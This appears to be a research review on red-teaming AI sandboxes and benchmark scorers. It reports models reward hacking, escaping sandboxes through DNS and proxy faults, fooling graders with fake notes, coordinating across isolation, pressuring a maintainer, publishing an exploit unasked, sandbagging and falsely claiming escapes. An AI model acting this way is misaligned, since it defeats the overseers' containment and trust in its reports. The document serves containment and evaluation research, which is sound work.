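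The ten exploits prove that the flaws they used were real, but the only evidence for the other reported flaws is the coding agent's reading of the code. The MLE-bench exploit is debatable because it relied on data from the public internet, and BenchJack's instructions for some set-ups forbid the agent to download files in order to cheat.

BenchJack can read the scoring code, which a tested agent often cannot see. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show frontier models using these exploits in normal tests, and that some might be hard for a model to construct. But they point out that models do reward hack unprompted. METR, for example, saw it in more than 30% of its runs with two models from 2025.

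### Attack, repair and attack again

Wang, Li and colleagues then added a second coding agent to repair the benchmarks. It receives the working exploit and the list of flaws, and changes the benchmark's code. BenchJack then audits the repaired version and tries to build a new exploit. The cycle ends when BenchJack can't build one, or when the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

After one round of repairs, almost none of the original exploits still worked. But BenchJack found new ones when it attacked again, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four of the ten benchmarks. The table shows the results for seven of the ten.

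| Benchmark | Tasks still exploitable after the first repair | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 52 of 812 (6%) | Weak text matching |
| OSWorld | 29 of 369 (8%) | Scoring of tasks that are meant to be impossible |
| SWE-bench Pro | 171 of 731 (23%) | Trust in test output |
| NetArena | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) | The scorer runs the agent's code |
| SWE-bench Verified | 400 of 500 (80%) | Trust in test output |
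| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 (90%) | Agent and scorer share a container |
| Terminal-Bench | 228 of 241 (95%) | Agent and scorer share a container |

The paper lists 89 tasks for Terminal-Bench elsewhere, so the percentage is a better guide there than the count.

The difference between the top and bottom of the table comes mostly from the original design. Wang, Li and colleagues found that repairs held best when the data the scorer reads came from a separate process, container or user account, so that the agent could not produce or alter it. An agent with administrator rights in the scorer's container can tamper with almost anything the scorer depends on, so a repair to the scoring code blocks one form of tampering and leaves the others.

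Several repairs failed for this reason. Some blocked files by name or size, and BenchJack adapted to the new rule. Others protected the scorer's messages on their way out of the container but could not guarantee that the messages were true. To fix such a benchmark, its developers would have to redesign it so that the scoring is out of the agent's reach.

The two versions of SWE-bench show how much design matters. Both ask agents to repair real software, but after the repairs SWE-bench Pro had stronger separation between the agent and the scoring. BenchJack still beat 23% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks overall, including about 64% of the Python tasks but none of the 465 in other languages.

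The team continued the cycle for three rounds on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four benchmarks where it had worked well. The share of exploitable tasks fell in each round and ended below 10% on all four, reaching zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The paper describes this as a fall from near 100%, which is true of every benchmark except AgentBench, where the share started at 33%.

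Zero here means that BenchJack could no longer build a working exploit. Claude Code was both attacker and defender, so both may have missed the same flaws. A repair can also make a scorer reject correct solutions. The main results track only exploitable tasks, so detecting this would take a separate test with solutions known to be correct.

### Missed flaws and false reports

Wang, Li and colleagues don't estimate how many flaws BenchJack missed or what share of the 219 it reported were false. Later rounds of the repair cycle kept producing new exploits, which suggests that the first audits were incomplete. But the miss rate can't be calculated from those exploits, because the repairs may have created some of the new openings, and BenchJack may have found others earlier but not needed them.

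SandboxEscapeBench provides a rate of missed flaws, at least for planted ones. Opus 4.5 failed to escape in about half its attempts, although it may have noticed some of the flaws it could not use. The benchmark also shows how often models falsely claim to have escaped. In its failed attempts, DeepSeek-R1 did so 87% of the time and submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt. The false-claim rate was 67% for GPT-OSS-120B and 31% for GPT-5.2, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 made no false claims.

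A wrong flag is harmless in a benchmark because the scorer rejects it. In a real audit, someone has to check each claim, and a model that invents successes can waste a lot of their time. A laboratory can reduce the problem by planting its own flag outside the sandbox.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete figures. It describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool that also runs on Claude Code but looks for a broader range of faults. The tool reads a task's instructions, environment and scorer, and reports anything that would make the result misleading. The team ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was highest for AI safety and alignment benchmarks, at 42.2%.

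Most of these faults make a task unfair or impossible rather than easy to cheat. For example, the instructions may leave out a condition that the scorer checks, or the container may lack a program the agent needs. Such faults still matter for containment, as OpenAI's spreadsheet task with the missing documents showed.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues estimated how much the tool missed by comparing its reports with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed independently. The repairs covered 21 separate faults. The tool had found 14 of them (67%), or 17 (81%) counting partial matches. These figures do not account for faults that both the tool and the maintainers missed.

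To estimate how often the tool reported false flaws, the team checked a sample of 56 major findings by hand. It judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct, so between 9% and 27% were wrong, depending on whether partly correct findings count as wrong. The tool was more accurate when it could also read records of agents attempting the tasks. Of 25 major findings it made this way on SWE-bench Verified, 92% were fully correct. The reviewers may have been more inclined to agree with the tool because they were judging reports it had already written rather than searching for faults themselves.

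Across the benchmarks the tool audited both with and without records of agent runs, only about 53% of the major faults it found with the records also counted as major without them. An audit that reads only the code can therefore miss many problems that appear when an agent runs.

BenchGuard, the tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), looks for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment settings. It passes what it finds to human experts, who make the final decision.

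Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran both tools with the same model on two scientific benchmarks with already catalogued faults. On BixBench, which had 24 known faults, their own tool found 63% and BenchGuard found 54%. Each found 79% when partial matches were counted. On ScienceAgentBench, each found 10 of the 12 known faults.

On BixBench, under strict matching, half the reports from Auto Benchmark Audit and about 61% of those from BenchGuard matched nothing in the catalogue of known faults. Some of these reports were probably false, but others may have described real faults missing from the catalogue, so the figures are only an upper limit on the share of false reports.

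Under strict matching, these audits each found roughly half to five-sixths of the known faults. The sets of known faults were small, and most of the faults made tasks unfair or impossible, so the rates may not carry over to flaws that allow deliberate cheating or escapes.

### Models compared with human auditors

None of these studies gave people and models the same environment and the same amount of time. SandboxEscapeBench has expert estimates of how long each escape should take, but no experts attempted the scenarios under the models' conditions. The estimates also assume a person could look things up online, whereas the models had a network connection but no search tool.

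BenchJack was not compared with humans either, and it depends on earlier human work. Its eight classes come from incidents already reported, and the central weakness in SWE-bench was known before the audit. Wang, Li and colleagues claim that its advantage is scale. They also turned the eight classes into a 30-question checklist for people, but someone has to go through it again for every new benchmark and revision. BenchJack can repeat the work automatically, although this can be expensive for large benchmarks.

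Terminal-Bench 2 provides the closest thing to a direct comparison between Auto Benchmark Audit's reports and the maintainers' repairs. Under strict matching, the tool missed seven faults that the maintainers repaired. It also reported faults in tasks that the maintainers had left unchanged. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked 11 of those reports by hand and judged eight fully correct.

Each side found several faults that the other had not dealt with. There are too few faults to judge which side is better, and the maintainers had not set out to find every fault and may have known about some without repairing them. Still, the result suggests that a laboratory would find more faults by using both human reviewers and a model than by replacing the reviewers with a model.

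## Whether the attacking model represents the systems to be tested

The detection rates from planted escapes and benchmark audits apply to the specific models, prompts and budgets used. A laboratory that attacks its own sandbox wants to know about a different model that it will test there later.

An attacking model can represent the ability or the behaviour of the system to be tested. If it is at least as good at finding and exploiting flaws, it has a good chance of finding any flaw that system could use. If it also behaves like that system, its results indicate how often an escape would happen in an ordinary test. The same preparations rarely achieve both, because most ways of making an attacker stronger also make it less like a system that is just trying to finish its task.

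### Preparing the attacking model

| Choice | What it adds | What it makes unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the model's refusals | The model tries attacks it would otherwise decline | Little, if the system under test will also run with reduced refusals |
| Tell the model to escape | The whole budget goes into the search | A system under test has another task and may never look for a way out |
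| Supply source code and settings | The model can find flaws by reading | Most tested systems see only what is inside the sandbox |
| Give hints | The test shows whether the model can exploit a suspected weakness | The model no longer has to discover it |
| Allow a large token budget | Attacks can be long, and the model can try again | A single ordinary run usually ends much sooner |
| Use a cooperating team | Agents divide the work and share what they learn | Tested agents are supposed to be isolated from each other |
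| Start outside the inner layers | The outer barrier faces an attack even if the inner one holds | The agent has control that it did not have to win |

Some of these choices affect the result more than they appear to. In SandboxEscapeBench, for example, Marchand and colleagues used a short prompt and did not try to overcome refusals, so a model's score reflects its willingness to attempt an escape as well as its ability.

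Reducing a general model's refusals also does not make it the strongest available attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, to find vulnerabilities and test how attackers could exploit them. Before its release in November, GPT-6 Cyber took part in the attacks on OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra did not refuse.

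The goal determines which routes the model tries. Marchand and colleagues excluded hardware side channels, escapes from the virtual machine and attempts to persuade the people running the test. The campaign that OpenAI described in October covered the first two, but none of its three goals mentioned persuading people. This omission matters because an agent in the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges did put pressure on a human maintainer.

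A team of attacking agents is realistic, because in July agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. An attack by a single agent would therefore understate the risk in an environment that runs hundreds of agents at once.

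Starting an agent outside the inner layers is also realistic. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The network controls blocked the second agent's first attempt to reach the internet from there, but the agent then got past them through the package proxy.

When two barriers are tested separately, multiplying their escape rates can understate the chance that an agent gets through both. Suppose agents get out of the inner sandbox in 10% of attempts, and agents that start outside it reach the internet in 10% of theirs. Multiplying gives 1%, but this is correct only if the two outcomes are independent. An agent that can break the inner sandbox is probably better than average at breaking the outer barrier, and may bring a password it found on the way, so the true figure could be much closer to 10%.

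### A model told to look and a model stuck on its task

OpenAI's models have found ways out of sandboxes both when instructed to and while doing other tasks. In the September incident, according to Diario TI, the agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. After its search tool returned nothing useful and it failed to reach search engines directly, it found the DNS fault and used it to query a public chatbot.

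*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a similar case. When its permitted proxy failed, an internal research model wrote its own network code and probed cloud services to try to reach the internet. Another model tried to deceive AI graders with fake notes, which is an attack on scoring integrity. Marchand and colleagues cite an earlier case from 2024, in which OpenAI's o1 model, during a hacking test, found a misconfigured service on the machine running the test and used it to read protected files.

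The chance of an unprompted escape depends on three things:

*chance of escape = chance that the task gives the model a reason to look × chance that it then looks × chance that it gets out once it looks*

A model ordered to escape a sandbox does not need its own reason to look for a way out, or to decide whether to look. An instructed attack therefore mainly measures whether the model can escape once it looks, and the measured success rate may be too high for an ordinary run with less time and no source code.

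Training can change whether a model looks for a way out of its sandbox without being told to. In its account of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI says that previous models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. One example came from a test unrelated to hacking, which measured how efficiently the model could train a small language model. Ordering the earlier models to attack the sandbox could not have revealed this difference, because they too would have looked for a way out when told to.

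A more capable model can also be better behaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on whether models decline to exploit a honeypot, or decoy target, while working on difficult ExploitGym tasks. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* gives figures for what is apparently the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol went outside the permitted target in 48% of cases, and Astra never did, although Astra scored higher on ExploitGym itself (42.4% compared with 30.3%). A laboratory that judged the two models only by how well they attack when instructed would have expected Astra to go outside the permitted target more often.

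The honeypot result calls for some caution. The article says that Sol ran without safeguards but does not say whether Astra did. OpenAI also designed the test after the July incident, so it covers a temptation the company already knew about. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, by contrast, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model's behavior evidently depends a great deal on the situation, so a good result in one situation does not carry over to all others.

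An evaluator also cannot assume that the system under test will never look for a way out of the sandbox. In *What went wrong*, a CNN report from July, Gold says that all the frontier models the institute had recently tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. This shows that the tendency to cheat is common, but not how often it leads to an escape, because the report gives no rates and cheating includes shortcuts inside the sandbox.

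If a model is told to escape a sandbox and succeeds, that is good evidence that a route exists and that a model of that ability can use it, but poor evidence of how often a model would use it unprompted. To estimate that, a laboratory would need runs in which nobody mentions escape. For example, it could give the model an ordinary task with a missing file and record what the model does.

OpenAI has used a related method to make its long-running models safer, building tests from failures it had already seen. It says that a useful test should match real runs in variety and length. Models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in actual use. Rare behaviour would still be hard to catch. If a model left the sandbox in one of every 47,000 runs, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's models reached real systems, a laboratory that ran a thousand blocked tasks would have about a 2% chance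 of seeing it happen.

The attacking model's training history matters as well. OpenAI's technical report says that the research agents that built a new message board on 8 July had been in training while the earlier board and an unintended internet connection were available. That training may have taught them that such things were worth looking for, though the report does not show that it caused them to build the new board. An equally skilled attacker with a different history might not have tried to build one. This is a reason to include a copy of the system under test among the attackers, even if a specialist model is better at hacking.

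### When the system under test is the stronger model

A laboratory often builds an environment to test a new model, which may be better at hacking than any model available to attack the environment first. Results from Firefox suggest how much a weaker attacker can miss. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, said that several generations of frontier models had already helped to harden the browser's code, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed as high severity. The article does not give the budgets of the earlier searches, so GPT-6 Cyber may have found some of these flaws because it searched for longer, not because it was a better model.

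ExploitGym gives a more direct comparison between generations. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%. The next generation might be able to exploit flaws that an attacker of the older generation could find but not use.

The gap is wider for outside evaluators. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports that on 1 September OpenAI officials called Astra significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's most advanced public model. An outside firm preparing an environment for Astra without early access to it would have had to attack with a weaker model. The launch only partly improved the firm's position, because the public version of Astra refuses to write working exploits and OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to customers it had approved.

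Giving a weaker attacker source code and a large budget can make up for some of its lack of skill, but this becomes expensive as the gap between the attacker and the systems to be tested grows. In SandboxEscapeBench, each doubling of the budget brought a similar gain. If that gain were five percentage points, an attacker would need 16 times the budget to close a gap of 20 points and 256 times to close a gap of 40.

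Extra information has limits too, since hints did little for GPT-5 in the same benchmark once its budget was large.

Another reply is that a developer can train a specialist to attack its sandbox. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% on ExploitGym is also higher than Astra's 42.4%, so the attacker can be a better hacker than the general model the developer plans to test. However, a specialist may be narrow. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red to attack through prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take control of an agent. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, GPT-Red is weak at long, back-and-forth attacks and at hiding instructions in images, and human testers still catch things it misses. Prompt injection differs from escaping a sandbox, but a specialist in escapes could have similar blind spots that a general model might not share.

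Supporters also recommend repeating the attack as models improve, which OpenAI does with its strongest models. This works well once a new model exists, but somebody still has to run that model for the first time, in an environment that only weaker models have attacked.

To reduce this risk, a laboratory can first attack the environment with its best existing model and fix the weaknesses it finds. It can then let the new model attack a copy behind an additional barrier, with no outside connections, before using the environment for ordinary tests. Only weaker models have attacked the additional barrier, so it should be as simple as possible. If the new model is still in training, the laboratory also has to decide how often to repeat the attack, because last month's checkpoint may be weaker than the current one.

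### Whether a model could keep a flaw to itself

An attacking model that reports no flaws may have found one and left it out. Researchers call intentional underperformance sandbagging. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists it among its research categories, which cover abilities that could pose a risk of severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for regular tracking.

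OpenAI reported some evidence of this ability when it launched Astra. According to Finance.ua, Astra could hide strategic underperformance in adversarial tests and sometimes avoided detection in sabotage tasks. These tests openly prompted the model to evade oversight, and OpenAI found no evidence that it concealed information in its ordinary reasoning. The results therefore give no reason to think that Astra hides strategic underperformance during a security search.

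*OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra is more likely than its predecessors to conceal or disguise its reasoning, although it cannot yet do so consistently on more complicated problems. Searching a large environment for unknown flaws is a complicated problem, so people who read the model's reasoning would probably still notice a deliberate omission in many cases. OpenAI also said that the model is getting better at covering its tracks, so this reassurance is temporary.

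If the attacking model deliberately leaves a flaw out of its report, this matters more than it would in most security work, because the flaw stays in the sandbox and a model from the same family may later run there. None of OpenAI's published findings describes a model that did this. Other causes of a missing flaw, such as a refusal or an early stop, are much more common and usually leave a trace in the transcript, whereas a deliberate omission might not.

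Planted flaws offer a partial check, because a model that underperforms on everything will miss many of them and the laboratory will notice. The check would fail if the model recognised the planted flaws and reported them but left out a real one. A second attacking model from a different developer would help, since it is less likely to leave out the same flaw, but the laboratory would have to trust that developer's model with details of its infrastructure.

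### The Mythos model that escaped on request

An attacking model can also do more than it was asked to. Researchers at Anthropic double-checked a container's security by asking an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to break out and send a message to Sam Bowman, a safety researcher. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the model developed a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit", reached the internet and emailed Bowman. It then posted details of the exploit on public websites without being asked.

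Accounts of the episode differ on whether the model was told to contact the researcher. Gold's CNN report suggests that the email was unexpected. Understanding AI, Futurism and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* all say that contacting the researcher was part of the instructions, so the unrequested step was the publication. According to Futurism, the model got onto the internet through a system that was supposed to reach only a few predetermined services. OpenAI's package proxy had the same class of weakness.

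Anthropic uses the word "recklessness" for cases in which a model appears to ignore explicit or common-sense safety constraints. The escape was one of several examples. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also mentions an early Mythos version that shut down more jobs than its instructions covered, and a case in which the model published internal code against the user's wishes. Anthropic says its examples come from earlier versions with weaker safeguards.

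The model got out of the container, which answered the researchers' question. But its goal required sending a real message to a real person, so success gave it a working internet connection. A safer design would have placed a stand-in for Bowman's mailbox inside a second barrier, so that the model could show it could leave the container without being able to publish anything. The test would have been somewhat less realistic, since it would have shown only that the model could reach the place where the laboratory put the stand-in.

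Developers can also train the attacker to stay within the scope that researchers set, as OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes. In the honeypot test, the trained model avoided the out-of-scope service in 99.93% of runs without deployment safety instructions and in all runs with them. Even the lower rate is far better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although it would mean about seven breaches in 10,000 runs.

This training makes the exercise safer but the attacker less representative. A model that respects its scope may ignore a weakly protected service just outside it, while a system under test that is stuck on a task may try to use that service. The laboratory should therefore authorise the attacker to try every service that a tested system could conceivably reach, including those that no tested system is supposed to use.

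### What an isolated copy can leave out

An isolated copy is safer to attack than the live environment, but it can reveal only the flaws it reproduces. OpenAI attacked purpose-built copies before it resumed training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents found misconfigurations in services the company runs and previously unknown flaws in open-source software. So the copies must have reproduced at least some real configuration errors.

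Whether a copy includes an error depends on how the error arose. If a laboratory builds the live system and the copy from the same configuration files, a mistake in those files will appear in both, but a firewall rule that an engineer later changes by hand on the live system will be missing from the copy. Testing on a copy could also have missed the open connection in Irregular's scenario if the copy had been built without outside connections.

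The laboratory also has to copy enough of the system around the sandbox. The Stack argues that before July, OpenAI's engineers were strengthening the sandbox while nobody paid enough attention to a vulnerable connection across its perimeter. Attacking a perfect copy of the sandbox alone would have tested only the part the engineers were already working on. To be useful, the copy would have needed to include the package proxy and its credentials.

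Parts of the live environment are almost impossible to copy. In July, agents used passwords and keys that strangers had accidentally exposed on the public internet, and no isolated environment can include everything available there. A new copy also lacks the files, accounts and messages that build up when thousands of agents use the live system. The laboratory could add these by loading a recent snapshot of the shared services, after replacing any real passwords with false ones.

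Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses models to search its systems for configuration errors, excessive permissions and unintended connections. This partly addresses the problem. A search that only reads settings is much less dangerous than an attack, so a laboratory can run it on the live environment, then compare the live settings with those of the copy and investigate every difference.

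This division of work covers more than either exercise would alone, but a comparison of settings can miss files that agents add. The notes that OpenAI's agents left in the package proxy in May were ordinary files, so the live settings could have matched the copy's exactly while the message board grew.

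## What it proves when an attack finds nothing

If a capable attacker is run against a faithful copy of a laboratory's environment and neither escapes nor gets an unearned score, the environment may be sound, or the attacker may have missed a flaw.

A failed attack shows only that this attacker did not get out by the routes it tried. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows "the presence, not the absence, of bugs". A successful attack is easier to interpret. If an agent retrieves a flag that the laboratory kept outside the sandbox, there is a way out, and the laboratory can repeat the attack to rule out a mistake.

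In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for errors. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, contrasts this with formal verification, which can prove something about every possible input. A fuzzer that runs for a year without finding a vulnerability has still tried only some of the possible inputs. Böhme cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that such a search justifies no confidence, but he thinks statistics can still yield something useful from it.

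A single successful attack is weak evidence of how often failures would happen. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to compare two possible failure rates, such as 1% and 0.5%. If 520 independent trials produce one failure, the lower rate becomes more likely, because a rate of 1% would usually produce about five. For containment, though, finding one escape route is usually reason enough to close it.

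### The limit that failed attempts set

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If *p* is the same every time and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The laboratory can then ask how large *p* could be before *n* failures in a row became a surprise. Statisticians usually count an outcome as surprising if it has less than a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

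For more than about 30 attempts, this limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Failed attempts | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Doctors use the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths or complications.

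The limit means that at any higher true rate, a series of failures this long would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit. A limit of 1% can be less reassuring than it sounds, because if the true rate were 1%, 10,000 further attempts would produce about 100 escapes.

Engineers who build systems that must almost never fail have long had this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that testing could not establish the extreme reliability some systems need, even in combination with other evidence. Their later paper, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), proposes an experiment to check a theory based on the assessor's confidence that the software contains no relevant faults. An assessor who is 90% sure that a sandbox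 has no way out can put the chance of an escape at no more than 10%, however many runs follow. A limit on the success rate of each run gives no such lasting bound, because even a small rate leads to an escape eventually. But the assessor needs evidence to justify the 90%, and failed attacks alone are weak evidence.

Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs show how little 300 ordinary runs can reveal about a rare failure. If each incident counts as one run and every run carries the same risk, the chance that 300 runs would miss such a failure is:

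*(1 − 3/141,006)^300 ≈ 0.994, or 99.4%*

To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, a laboratory would need about 141,000 runs, roughly as many as Anthropic reviewed.

Treating the incidents as three runs is a simplification. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that they involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. Counting six runs lowers the chance of missing the failure only to 98.7%. The risk also varied between runs, which is a more serious problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all the incidents, including a fourth that came to light later, happened in environments built by one partner. A few runs in the right scenario might have exposed a fault that any number of runs elsewhere would have missed.

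According to Anthropic, the fourth incident was discovered late because the company's first scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. An attempt counts as a failure when nobody detects a success, so the limit also depends on how well the laboratory checks its runs.

### Why a directed attack needs fewer runs

Supporters of adversarial validation can reply that nobody had asked the model to escape in these runs. If there is a way out, a model told to escape should succeed in a far larger share of runs.

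Suppose a system tries to escape the sandbox in one ordinary run in 1,000 and succeeds in 5% of those attempts. It would escape once in 20,000 runs on average, so the laboratory would need about 60,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an escape. If an equally able model tries to escape in every run and also succeeds 5% of the time, the laboratory needs only 59 runs for the same chance.

This is a good reply when the attacker is at least as capable as the system under test. But the 1% limit from 300 failed attacks then applies only to runs in which a system looks for a way out. The laboratory seldom knows how often the system would look for one, so the cautious choice is to assume that it always does and keep the limit at 1%.

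Kaur's method for calculating how much one failed attack should change an assessor's mind was written for tests of models, but it also works for sandboxes. It uses the probability that the attack would succeed if there were a flaw and the probability that it would appear to succeed if there were none. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed attack divides the odds of a flaw by nine. In Kaur's example, a fixed list of prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 failure would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. But if the attack appeared to succeed equally often with and without a flaw, its failure would provide no evidence.

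To estimate the first figure, a laboratory needs a positive control, such as a copy of the sandbox with a known flaw. GPT-5's 40% success rate at the middle level of SandboxEscapeBench provides a rough guide. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a sandbox has a flaw of middle difficulty, and that the laboratory's checks catch every false success. One failed attempt by GPT-5 would lower that estimate to about 38%. For a flaw at the two highest levels, where GPT-5 never escaped, the estimate would stay at about 50%.

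This calculation applies to whole campaigns, not to each step of a long attack. Kaur points out that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, has completed one trial. A second trial has to start with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. The work of a team of agents that share their discoveries also counts as one trial. By the counting rule alone, one failed campaign rules out only success rates above 95%, no matter how many tokens it used. A positive control can justify a stronger conclusion, but someone has to run the whole campaign against it.

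### When attacks are not independent

Separate attacks may not be independent. If a laboratory starts 300 runs from a few prompts, runs that share a prompt will tend to try the same things. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 12 groups of 25 runs and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, so the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. The correction is only approximate, and if every attack has failed, the laboratory cannot measure the correlation from the results and has to assume a value or take one from a positive control.

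When tests are correlated, a series without any failures can justify less confidence than a series with a few. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows this for some scenarios in the assessment of safety-critical software, such as that in nuclear power plants and self-driving cars. One possible explanation is that a series without failures may mean the tests are repeating each other, whereas an isolated failure shows that the outcome can change from one test to the next. Similarly, if 300 attacks all stop at the same login service, the laboratory has learned a lot about that service but very little about what is behind it.

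Some of this dependence is easy to reduce. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a language model tends to get right or wrong together. Independently drawn answers from one model showed no detectable pattern of this kind, but one appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Although the study did not involve attacks on sandboxes, it suggests that a laboratory should vary the seeds and the prompts.

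However, new seeds will not fix a blind spot. A model that does not recognise a class of flaw may miss it in every run. The calculated limit may still be correct for that model, but it provides no useful information about a model without the blind spot.

Using several models helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. It concluded that asking all three adds only slightly to asking one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

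Those results come from forecasts and test questions, and models' mistakes may differ more when they search for a way out of a sandbox. Still, a laboratory that picks the two strongest models may get two that miss many of the same flaws. Human attackers or a conventional fuzzer might add more variety than a second model, even if they find fewer flaws.

### Estimating what an attack missed

An attack that finds some flaws gives the laboratory more information than one that finds none, because the laboratory can use the pattern of discoveries to estimate what remains. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

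The simplest way to estimate how many flaws an attack missed is to plant some beforehand. For example, a laboratory might secretly add 10 flaws to a copy of its environment, and the attacking model might find 8 of them along with 12 real ones. If the model finds real flaws at the same 80% rate, the environment has 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 real flaws, of which 3 remain undiscovered.

Biologists estimate the size of wild animal populations in a similar way. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, they catch and tag some animals, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags. The planted flaws correspond to the tagged animals.

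With only ten planted flaws, the estimate is very rough. A model that finds eight of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, which would put the number of real flaws between 12 and 27. The error may be larger if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones, as published flaws like those in SandboxEscapeBench tend to be. If the model finds 80% of the planted flaws but only 40% of the real ones, its 12 discoveries imply 30 real flaws, and 18 remain undiscovered instead of three. A laboratory could get a more accurate estimate by planting flaws from its own past incidents, as long as the attacking model has not seen the incident reports.

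Two teams can provide an estimate without planted flaws. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it finds half of all flaws, its ten discoveries imply a total of 20:

*12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20*

Together, the teams found 16 different flaws, so four remain. This method, called capture-recapture, requires the laboratory to record which flaws only the first team found, which only the second found and which both found, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sets out. Someone must therefore decide whether two differently worded reports describe the same flaw.

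A larger overlap lowers the estimate. Suppose OpenAI-style hints had led both teams to the same places, so that they shared eight flaws instead of six. The estimate would drop to 15, suggesting only one flaw remained. Easy flaws also lower the estimate, even if the teams never communicate, because both teams find them. Shared blind spots are worse because they can't be detected from the results. If the environment contained another ten flaws that neither team could recognise, the lists would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 20.

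The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on the network and the other on the host, they will find few flaws in common because they looked in different places. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that this kind of method needs at least four inspectors to give suitable results when people inspect software documents. Four runs of the same model would reach that number but would not provide four independent views.

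A third method, Good-Turing estimation, uses the number of flaws that turned up only once to estimate the chance that the next run will find a new one. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces this method. Suppose a laboratory makes 200 runs and leaves each flaw in place until the end. Several flaws turn up repeatedly, but four turn up only once, each in a different run. The estimated chance that the next run will find a new flaw is 4 ÷ 200, or 2%.

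Any one of the 200 runs could have come last, and it would have found something new only if it found a flaw that no other run did. Four of the runs found such a flaw, so the estimated chance that the next run finds a new one is 4 in 200, or 2%. That figure is a probability and doesn't give the number of flaws that remain. If the chance really is 2% per run, another 50 runs would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one new flaw.

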